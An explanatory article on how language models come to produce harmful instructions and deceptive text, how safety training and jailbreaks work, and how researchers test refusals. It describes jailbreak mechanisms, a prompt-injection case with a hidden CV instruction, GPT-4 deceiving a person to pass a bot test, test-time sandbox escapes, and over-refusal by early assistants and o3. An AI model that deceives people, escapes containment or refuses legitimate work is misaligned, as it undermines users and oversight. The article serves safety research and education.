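# Harmful Instructions and Deceptive Text from Language Models, and How They Relate to Jailbreaking

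## What are harmful instructions, deceptive text and jailbreaks?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a large body of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them to draft letters, explain homework and write software, but they can also write text that most developers do not want their products to write, such as directions for committing a crime or a message that pretends to be from the reader's bank. Developers therefore give their models safety training, a later stage of training that teaches a model which requests to decline and how to answer sensitive ones. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to provide what its developers trained it to withhold.

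Jailbreaks and harmful output only partly overlap. Models also write harmful text without being jailbroken, and the answer a jailbreak produces may be useless.

### How a model comes to write harmful text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model receives passages of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. After weeks or months of training on billions or trillions of examples, the developer has a "base model" that can continue almost any kind of text.

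The training procedure does not separate welcome knowledge from unwelcome. Opening a lock that one owns, for example, is a harmless skill. The web holds locksmiths' manuals, hobbyists' forums, crime novels and news reports of burglaries, and a model that predicts all of these well has learned a good deal about how locks work and how people explain opening them. It has also seen fraudulent and honest letters, which share most of their phrases. Developers filter the text beforehand to remove some of the harmful material, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that such general learning still leaves models with some capabilities and tendencies that their developers do not want. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them at this stage.

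Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it examples of good answers and reward the outputs that people prefer. Safety training usually happens at this stage, but developers can leave it out and keep the rest. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's model GPT-4o. OpenAI researchers filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of its post-training data, then trained it to answer every query. It became a working assistant that had never learned to refuse, because refusal is something developers add to a model that could otherwise write harmful text.

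### Instructions must be correct, deception must be believed

Harmful instructions are text that helps someone carry out harm. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) lists examples such as advice on building weapons, committing crimes such as cyberattacks, or harming oneself. Text on a dangerous subject is not necessarily harmful in this sense. In the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI rules out detailed instructions for building a bomb but also wants users to be free to explore and debate challenging topics. Such a line would permit an essay on why cheap padlocks are insecure, but not directions for getting through a particular neighbour's door. Many instructions fall in between because they are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, as with an explanation of how to open a lock that could help either its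 owner or a burglar.

Deceptive text is text meant to make a reader believe something false or mistake who is writing. In *Real Fakes*, a study of how online fakes interfere with knowledge, the philosopher Harris (2022) notes that automated accounts and human trolls can deceive through both the content they share and their pretended identities. Accurate text can still deceive, so a check for false statements will miss some deceptive text. For example, a glowing review of a padlock may be accurate in every detail but deceive readers because the customer who supposedly wrote it does not exist. Harris also allows that a fake news story could be true by accident, since he counts a story as fake when its makers were not aiming at accuracy.

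Instructions and deceptive text also fail in different ways. Instructions have to work on something like a lock, a computer or a chemical, so they fail if one essential step is wrong, however well written or confident they are. Wrong instructions can still hurt the person who follows them, but that is not the harm the person intended. Deceptive text can succeed without being accurate, as long as somebody believes it, and a swindler who writes to thousands of people may need only a handful of believers. A model prone to fluent, confident error will therefore write poor instructions but may write quite serviceable deceptive text.

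Researchers need an expert or a practical trial to find out whether harmful instructions would work, while they need to test a text on readers to find out whether it deceives them.

Deceptive text can do some kinds of harm without being believed. Harris describes propaganda that floods readers with incompatible stories so that they hesitate to believe anything. He also takes up a comparison by another philosopher, Don Fallis, with harmless snakes that have the colouring of venomous ones. As the harmless snakes become more common, the colouring becomes a less reliable sign of venom for predators. By the same reasoning, a genuine message from a bank becomes weaker evidence that the bank is writing when convincing imitations are common.

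A single conversation with a chatbot can produce both harmful instructions and deceptive text, such as advice on how to run a fraud and the letter that the victim receives.

### What a jailbreak is, and what it is not

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack that the system's own user makes through the prompt, "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Because this definition depends on intention, a failed attempt still counts. Under a stricter definition, an attack is a jailbreak only if the model gives the answer it should have withheld. When a study reports a number of jailbreaks, it may therefore be counting attempts or only successes.

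People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and these turn the model against its own user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. The user is the victim in this case, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the target is the developer's restrictions. The recruiter's model also produces only a favourable score, which safety training would not normally withhold.

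David C traces the weakness to the way models work. A conventional database can keep commands separate from the data they act on, but a language model predicts the next token from a single run of text, with no built-in boundary between its operator's instructions and text written by a stranger. Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people were using the term to mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself.

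Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap. NIST describes cases in which an injected instruction is itself a jailbreak. Official definitions also vary. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of security weaknesses, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A published figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include jailbreaks.

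A model's own mistakes differ from deliberate deception and jailbreaks. Bengio and colleagues use the term "hallucination" for inaccurate or misleading output that a model presents as fact. If a chatbot recommends the wrong tool for a lock, its answer is false, but nobody was trying to mislead the owner or had bypassed a safeguard. Mistakes can still do serious harm. GAO, for example, classes a system's failure to discourage a user's interest in self-harm as inadvertently harmful.

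Another kind of deception arises in the model itself. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from chatbots' errors and from the scams and propaganda that people make with AI. They define deception as a regular pattern of behaviour that gives others false beliefs and serves some end other than telling the truth, and they deliberately leave open whether an AI system has beliefs or goals. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to get past an online test meant to keep out bots, and it persuaded a person to solve the test by pretending to be a human with impaired vision. A swindler might have asked a model for the same sentence, but this case belongs in a different category because the pretence came from the system's pursuit of its task.

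Their definition is broad enough to include models that repeat common misconceptions because human writers do, which many people would simply call error. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), argues that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive to deceive will inevitably do so under the right external conditions. This strong claim about how AI systems behave has little bearing on cases where a person asks for a fraudulent letter and gets one. In those cases, as *The evolution of deception* (2021) puts it, the programs are "merely tools in the hands of human agents", and it is the person who intends to deceive.

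### Three routes to harmful output

Harmful text can reach the person who wants it because the model simply complies, because someone overcomes its safeguards, or because it has none.

In simple compliance, a model fulfills a harmful request without being tricked. GAO explains that misuse is possible because generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. Someone locked out of a shed and someone planning to rob it can type the same question. The distinction is even harder to make with deceptive text. Delivery companies write to people about missed parcels, so a request for such a message looks like ordinary office work, and the message is deceptive only when someone else sends it. A model may comply because its developer decided to allow that kind of request despite the risk, or because the model misjudged the request.

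Jailbreaks belong to the second route. They often have to get past more than the model itself, because many chatbots also include a classifier, a separate model that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks or flags the harmful ones. A user may overcome the model's refusal and still see no answer because the classifier blocks it. Testing the bare model can therefore give quite different results from testing the finished product.

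The third route is to use a model that has no safeguards to overcome. Base models and helpful-only models are examples, though developers often don't release them. Open-weight models matter more here, since anyone can download their parameters and run or alter them outside the developer's control. NIST notes that further training can remove a model's refusals, and GAO notes that cybercriminals modify AI systems for their own use. Once someone has removed the refusals, they no longer need a jailbreak. Open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the leading closed ones, but the gap is not large. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put them less than a year behind.

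These problems need different remedies. Making a model more resistant to jailbreaks won't stop it from writing a fraudulent letter when simply asked, or stop a criminal from misusing an altered copy on their own computer.

### Four conditions for harm

Instructions from a language model contribute to harm only if the model answers the request, the answer is good enough, it adds something to what the person could already find, and the person can act on it, so generating harmful text does not by itself harm anyone.

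The owner of a locked shed asks a chatbot how to open the lock. The chatbot may refuse because the request resembles a burglar's. Refusing a legitimate request because it looks like a harmful one is called over-refusal. If the chatbot does answer, its instructions must fit the kind of lock on the door and contain no mistake that would make them fail. Many tests would count a long, confident reply about the wrong mechanism as an answer, even though it would not open the lock.

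Next comes the comparison with ordinary resources. The owner could have watched a video, borrowed a book or rung a locksmith. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the extent to which a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Researchers estimate a model's contribution with uplift studies, in which they compare people who have access to it with people who have only a baseline such as the internet. Where the outcome is success or failure, one can write

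uplift = P(success with the model and ordinary resources) − P(success with ordinary resources alone),

where P stands for probability. Suppose that 60 of 100 locked-out owners would get in with the help of the web, and that 65 would do so if they had a chatbot as well. The uplift is then five percentage points, even if the chatbot gave all hundred a correct answer. The invented numbers show why a high rate of answering, or even of correct answering, cannot by itself establish that a model makes people more capable.

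Finally, the owner has to carry out the task, which takes tools, a steady hand, some patience and being at the shed. More demanding projects may take money, materials, skilled helpers and months without attracting attention. Text provides none of these directly, although good advice can make some of them easier to get.

The same conditions apply to deceptive text, but they are easier to meet. The text is good enough if readers believe it. Most people can already write a lie, so a model often lowers the cost of deception rather than adding a new ability. Phishing, for example, uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords and other sensitive data. GAO cites an academic study which reported that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing by more than 95 percent. Acting on the text may take little more than sending it, though a swindler still has to reach the victims and find a way to collect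 the money.

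## How does safety training teach a model to refuse, and why does it fail?

Safety training affects the first condition for harm, which is whether the model answers at all. Developers can only adjust the model's weights until it is likely to refuse some requests and unlikely to refuse others, because it has no list of forbidden subjects for them to edit. Their methods have changed several times since 2022, largely because the earlier ones had faults.

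### Human preferences

Most safety training builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked model-written answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the kinds of answer people preferred. Finally, the language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

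This procedure teaches the model to do whatever the raters reward, which may not include refusing. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The raters agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the model had no single standard to learn.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. In some conversations, raters asked for ordinary help and picked the better of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, which is called red teaming, and picked the more harmful answer so that the reward model would learn to give such answers lower scores. The two goals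 conflicted, and a reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both kinds helped, especially in larger models.

Some early versions of the assistant nevertheless gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they advised users who voiced any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai, Jones and colleagues think this happened because refusing is easier to learn than helping. A flat "I can't answer that" probably gets a very good harmlessness score, and the model only has to learn to spot harmful requests. Because the raters had picked the worse answers, the data also gave the model little guidance on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. The researchers partly corrected the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

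### Principles in place of ratings

Later the same year, Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness ratings with a short list of written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave prompts from earlier red teaming to a helpful-only model, which typically wrote something harmful. They then had the model criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from the list, and rewrite it. After several rounds, they trained a model on the final rewrites.

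In a second stage, this new model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model picked the answer in each pair that better fit a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human ratings for helpfulness, then applied reinforcement learning as before. They used only about ten principles, which they say they chose "in a fairly ad hoc" way.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harmlessness ratings. The new assistant also explained its objections, whereas raters had rewarded the earlier assistant for evasive replies. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. A clearer advantage is that anyone can read the principles, and developers can change them without collecting tens of thousands of new ratings.

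The list has since grown to over 35,000 tokens in the version that Anthropic published in January 2026, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote it partly because its model Claude had trouble applying the earlier guidelines to new situations. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, although some absolute bans remain, including one on help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models and acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

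### Two weaknesses that came from the training itself

By 2023 developers had put a lot of work into refusals, but users were still getting around them. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations, both concerning how developers had trained the models.

They call one of them competing objectives. A chatbot's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, for following instructions and for being safe. These goals usually agree, but a request can set them against each other, so that a refusal would be an improbable piece of text or would break an innocent-looking instruction. The safety goal may then lose. Wei and colleagues point out that the conflict is part of the mathematics. In simplified form, InstructGPT's final stage of training maximised

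reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pre-training text),

where β and γ are numbers that the developers choose. The extra terms keep the model from losing its general abilities while it pursues reward. But they also mean that training trades safety off against other things, and a larger model trained towards the same goal faces the same trade-off.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model learns to understand many kinds of input that its safety training never covered. When a harmful request takes one of these forms, the model may answer as if it had had no safety training. Greater capability can make this worse. GPT-4 understood and answered certain unusual inputs that the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand well enough to give a useful reply.

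Wei and colleagues designed attacks from these two ideas and tried them on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 percent of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set based on the companies' own red teaming. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy. Their evidence for the causes is also indirect, because neither company had published its training data. Still, they used their theory to predict new failures, which is fairly persuasive evidence for it.

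Patching individual weaknesses did not solve the problem. Claude v1.3 resisted one popular family of attacks every time, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. But it also refused a harmless request presented in the same way and remained vulnerable to other attacks. Wei and colleagues concluded that models need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

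### Refusals that were only a few words deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a more specific fault in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, whose safety training mainly affected the first few words of a reply. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96 percent of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers gave the base version the opening words of a refusal to continue, its rate of harmful output fell from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once begun, usually continues.

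Safety training could therefore achieve most of its measured effect by changing only the start of a reply. To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions one token at a time over a set of harmful answers. The two differed sharply in the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is

P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h).

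Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor while leaving the second almost as it was in the base model. The model then looks safe in ordinary use, but if a reply begins in some other way, little remains to stop it.

Neither stage of training did much to teach the model to recover once it had started to comply with a harmful request. People who write example answers do not start to comply and then break off. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on replies it produces, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

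To teach Llama 2 the missing skill of recovering from a harmful start, Qi and colleagues trained it further on 256 examples of replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In tests where a harmful reply was already under way, the share of harmful continuations fell from 42–57 percent to 3–5 percent. The model scored about two percentage points lower on a test of general helpfulness. Further training on harmful examples could still remove its refusals.

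More recent work suggests that shallow refusal resulted from particular training choices. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard form of preference training with one that presents the material in stages. In three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard training, and the difference persisted well beyond the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal activity become easier to detect as a harmful reply gets longer. A model may therefore have the information it would need to stop while it is still writing the reply.

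### Reasoning about the policy before answering

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) presents a training method for its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The paper attributes many failures to earlier training, in which models had to reply at once, without working through difficult cases, and had to guess the rules from large numbers of examples. Even Constitutional AI used its principles to produce training data, without teaching their text to the model being trained.

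OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gives this model a request along with the relevant part of the company's safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A judge model that can also read the policy filters out poor results. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. Since the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns to recall and apply the rules without being shown them. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the policy.

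In OpenAI's own tests, its model o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without refusing more harmless requests. Earlier methods tended to improve one of these and worsen the other. The method also partly provides the parity between safety and capability that Wei and colleagues asked for, because a model that can work out what an unusual request means can use the same ability to check the request against the policy. OpenAI shows o1 doing this with a disguised request.

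### The same words from a nurse and a poisoner

Better reasoning cannot supply facts that are missing from the conversation. A nurse and a poisoner may use the same words to ask which common medicines are dangerous together. If, to use invented numbers, 10,000 people send that question and ten of them mean harm, a model that has only the words to go on must either refuse everyone, including the 9,990 with good reasons, or answer everyone, including the ten who mean harm. No amount of training on the text of requests would separate the two groups.

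The nurse could mention her job, but the poisoner could claim to be a nurse too. If the claim reliably led to fuller answers, it would soon become weak evidence. A hospital that runs its own service can check who its users are, and a company can look at an account's history, but these checks happen outside the model. Ouyang and colleagues noted in 2022 that whether an output is harmful depends on where people use it, and gave this as a reason it is hard to train a model to be harmless.

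Training a model to either answer or refuse works badly here because the model learns to respond to how suspicious a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical information about fireworks materials. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Anyone who wanted the information for a bad purpose would have every reason to use the neutral wording.

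Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer. A model trained in this way can answer in full, give general information without the details that would make it usable for harm, or decline and suggest something else. During reinforcement learning each answer receives the reward

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0 and so earn nothing. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1 and earn 0.1, while a safe general explanation with h = 0.6 would earn 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a safer alternative, so the model gains by offering something even when it cannot do what the user asked.

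OpenAI changed its written policy to match. The test for requests about wrongdoing is now "meaningful facilitation", or whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Under this test, the model can explain in broad terms how thieves steal cars but can't give detailed guidance. Explicit intent still matters, so if a user announces a plan to hurt people, the model should refuse even a question it would otherwise answer.

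To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one with the older method of training it to refuse. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90 percent of the new version's answers safe, against 87 percent of the older version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the older one in 30 percent. Automated grading rated the new version safer on dual-use requests but slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal acts. The researchers attribute that decline to lower-severity failures. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 was larger, though those two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On questions related to biological risk, graders put 15 percent of them in the two most harmful categories,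 compared with 43 percent of o3's.

Other developers and researchers are moving toward a similar approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replies that include explanations and alternatives, and proposes a way to add both while still refusing.

Judging the answer does not help the model distinguish the nurse from the poisoner, so both get the same general reply, which may be less than the nurse needs. The approach also seems better suited to instructions than to deceptive text. Instructions usually become less dangerous as they lose detail, so a partial answer can work as a compromise, but a fake message about a missed parcel has no such safer version.

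### Judging the task or the material

Users often give a model text to work on, and the text may be harmful even when the task is harmless. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested whether models detect harmful text in such tasks. They combined 1,357 harmful passages with nine everyday tasks, such as translating and summarising, and gave the combinations to nine models. They judged the models by the standard for professional translators, whose code of ethics requires them to refuse material that could harm the public.

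When asked to translate the passages, the nine models produced harmful output for an average of 51 percent of them. They did so much less often in tasks where they wrote mostly from their own knowledge. Newer models did not always do better. For each passage, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks, compared with 1.9 for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 0.2 for Llama 3.

The content of a passage made some difference, as well as the task. Passages of graphic violence got through in nearly five tasks on average, and hateful ones in fewer than one. In a smaller experiment with 94 hateful passages, Chu and colleagues told models to check the material for safety before translating it, and harmful output fell substantially. So at least some of the models could detect harmful material but did not check for it by default. This fits safety training that consists mostly of harmful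 requests, with few ordinary requests that have harmful material attached.

How serious the finding is depends on what a model ought to do. An uncensored model wrote the passages, and an automatic classifier labelled both the passages and the output. A faithful translation of a flagged passage is therefore likely to count as a failure, even when a court, a newspaper or a content moderator needs it. OpenAI has set a looser standard than the translators' code. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi summarises the company's rules as letting models transform most restricted material that a user supplies, including hazardous information, and absolutely prohibiting only sexual content involving minors. Some of the failures that Chu and colleagues count may therefore be behaviour OpenAI intended. The user also has the passage already, so a translation mainly makes it available to people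 who could not read the original.

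## How do researchers obtain harmful text in order to study it?

How researchers obtain harmful text depends on what they want to know. Someone asking how often a product refuses needs different material from someone asking what the model could write if it never refused.

### Fixed sets of requests

Researchers often use a fixed set of harmful requests. They send each request to a model, alone or as part of an attack, and a person or a judge model decides whether the reply answers it. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of requests judged to have been answered. Because anyone can use the same set, they can compare several models, or one model before and after a change.

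AdvBench (2023) contains 520 instructions written by a language model, with an average length of 12 words. HarmBench (2024) contains 510 instructions written by people, which are divided into seven subject categories and four functional categories, according to *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026). More than 5,700 papers cite these two sets and their main offshoots, according to *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026). *ALTSTEER*, which appeared in August 2026, still used AdvBench.

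In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier sets for following companies' terms of service and covering few kinds of crime. By their count, AdvBench covers five. They worked instead from California's statutes and the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on. From these they built an ontology, a structured map of concepts and their relations, which might record that arson applies to private property. It sorts 76 types of crime by whether the victim is a person, property, society or an animal. Earlier sets had largely ignored 41 of these types.

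The researchers then wrote 630 questions by hand, 4 to 20 for each crime. Each question had to be specific, answerable with checkable facts, and different from the others about the same crime. In tests on 16 models, questions about the newly covered crimes drew more harmful answers than questions about the familiar ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, did especially badly on human trafficking, which Tseng and colleagues say no earlier set included. Safety training may have concentrated on commonly tested subjects, though the experiment cannot confirm that.

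LJ-Bench has its own bias, because Tseng and colleagues assume that anyone who asks one of its questions means harm. A model therefore loses marks for answering a defence lawyer's reasonable question. The researchers also match the benchmark's crimes to Canadian, Chinese and United Nations legal frameworks, but acknowledge that legal definitions and thresholds vary between countries.

### How request sets go stale or mislead

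Many requests in the older sets are nearly identical. Golchin and Wetter measured the similarity of every pair of requests within each set and found that over 45 percent of AdvBench's requests had a near-duplicate. At a looser threshold, only about 11 percent were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, with 16 percent duplicated at the looser threshold. Tseng and colleagues note that more than 20 AdvBench requests are about bombs, so about 4 percent of a model's score depends on how it responds to that one subject.

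The sets are also small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at 100 to 500 requests, and some researchers test only 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 requests out of 150, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 58 percent. Duplicates increase the uncertainty, since twenty versions of one request provide little more information than one. Beyer and colleagues calculate that key results in OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment would have been statistically inconclusive on the public sets alone, though OpenAI also had larger internal sets.

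Golchin and Wetter also complain that the requests are worded with obvious bad intent, which they say is rare even among unskilled wrongdoers. A model could then score well by reacting to alarming words, much as o3 reacted to them in the two questions about fireworks. This is plausible, but they compared wording and did not count what wrongdoers really type. The Illinois News Bureau reports a similar criticism from Wang, who helped develop the test set JAMBench. He thinks people are more likely to ask about suicide or manipulating a partner than about making a bomb, and that researchers neglect such questions.

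Some requests are vague or not clearly harmful. For example, AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping only material that most or all developers would want their models to withhold, because otherwise a test penalises developers for material they deliberately allow. Sorting the requests can also introduce errors. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes using GPT-4o to label prompts as innocuous, dual-use or harmful. When the researchers checked 100 of the labels by hand, they agreed with 78.

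Published sets also lose value with age. Developers may train on the requests, deliberately or by accident, and the model then looks safer than it is because it has practised on the test. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing fresh requests every few months and keeping them out of training. Even without leaks, a set stops distinguishing between models once they all refuse nearly everything in it. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, address this with a formula from educational testing,

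p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where p is the probability that a model responds as it should, θ is the model's ability and β is the difficulty of the request. In this formula, one trial gives information about θ in proportion to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when the model passes half the time and about 0.01 when it passes 99 times in 100, so the easy request is worth roughly a twenty-fifth as much. Wang and colleagues estimated the difficulty of their requests by trying each one 40 times on nine reference models. They generate new requests only when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing ones.

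### Red teaming by people and by other models

Unlike a fixed list of prompts, human red teamers can follow up a revealing answer, change their approach and use expert knowledge. According to CNAS (2026), a US think tank, developers employ their own red teams and pay outsiders who report faults, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release. OpenAI also selects outside experts through an application process. Johnson (2026) reports in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that some of them work as little as five to ten hours a year.

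A red team can prove that a fault exists, but it cannot estimate how often ordinary users encounter it, because the testers are looking for failures. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. CNAS cites an Anthropic exercise in which testers spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests, though they did find narrower ones. That averages one attempt about every 31 seconds, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to how much thought went into them.

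In 2022 Perez, Huang and colleagues automated the process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote test questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. The method covered more text than any team of people could have written and read, but it could catch only the kinds of offence that the classifier recognised.

CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes how testers now also train attacker models by reinforcement learning, so the attacker improves with practice. Automated attacks can require a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues mention a widely used one that runs the target model 256,000 times for a single request, which helps explain why researchers test so few requests. When Beyer and colleagues ran this attack on one model with different but reasonable technical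 settings, its success rate varied from 71 to 85 percent. Wang and colleagues add that the failures found by such attacks are often specific to the model attacked, which makes it hard to compare two models by the failures found in each.

### Models that do not refuse

A helpful-only model lets researchers study harmful text without having to find a jailbreak. Developers use such models to measure what a system could do if its safeguards failed. If the released version answers a dangerous question badly, a tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Asking the helpful-only version the same question helps the tester find out which.

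Tests on models without safeguards don't measure how easily a member of the public could get the same answer. Outside researchers can rarely repeat these tests because developers seldom share the models. They can use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, but it may be weaker than the system they want to study. Testing without safeguards also needs careful containment. CyberScoop reports that AI systems recently got out of their isolated test environments ("sandbox escapes") during tests of hacking ability with the guardrails off.

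### Harmless questions as a stand-in

Harmful answers are dangerous to keep and need an expert to mark them, whichever model writes them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse questions that are safe to answer. They used maths problems, from school to competition level, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions related to biosecurity. All have known answers, so a program can check the replies.

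For some experiments, the researchers gave the models a standing instruction not to answer maths questions. Llama 3.1 70B then refused over 99 percent of the school maths problems, but the smaller 8B version refused only about 70 percent. After further training on examples of refusals, both versions refused about 95 percent.

They could not retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way, so they relied on the safety training it already had. They reworded maths problems to sound dangerous, such as by asking the model to add up bombs, and it refused about 93 percent of them. The strange wording might also have made the problems harder, so they wrote matching versions about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model solved.

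They then applied jailbreaks and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy before anything made it refuse. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost. For example, if a model gets 60 out of 100 answers right after a jailbreak, the tax is one third if it originally got 90 right, but zero if it originally got 60 right.

This design can show how a jailbreak affects a model's reasoning and recall, but not whether the model has any dangerous knowledge. Developers may have filtered such knowledge out of the training text, whereas school maths is common there. A refusal that researchers add for an experiment may also be easier to overcome than a developer's safety training, so the Claude experiment is a useful check. The method works much better for instructions than for deceptive text, because a fraudulent letter has no correct answer to compare it with.

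### The dispute over publication

Once researchers find a way past a model's refusals, they must decide how much to publish. Supporters of openness say others need the details to check a claim and repair their defences. Beyer and colleagues found that papers often omit technical settings that change the results, so other teams must spend time reconstructing them. Golchin and Wetter published all their prompts for this reason. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that without independent research nobody knows whether systems already in use are safe.

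Publication can also warn companies that would not otherwise hear of a problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

The case for restraint is that attackers can read the same papers. A developer can change a model it hosts but cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Longpre and colleagues want more reporting, but they complain that people post jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Jailbreaks can also have serious consequences for developers. Penn Today reports that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to pull its then-latest models, Fable and Mythos, over concerns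 that people could coax them into revealing security flaws in software.

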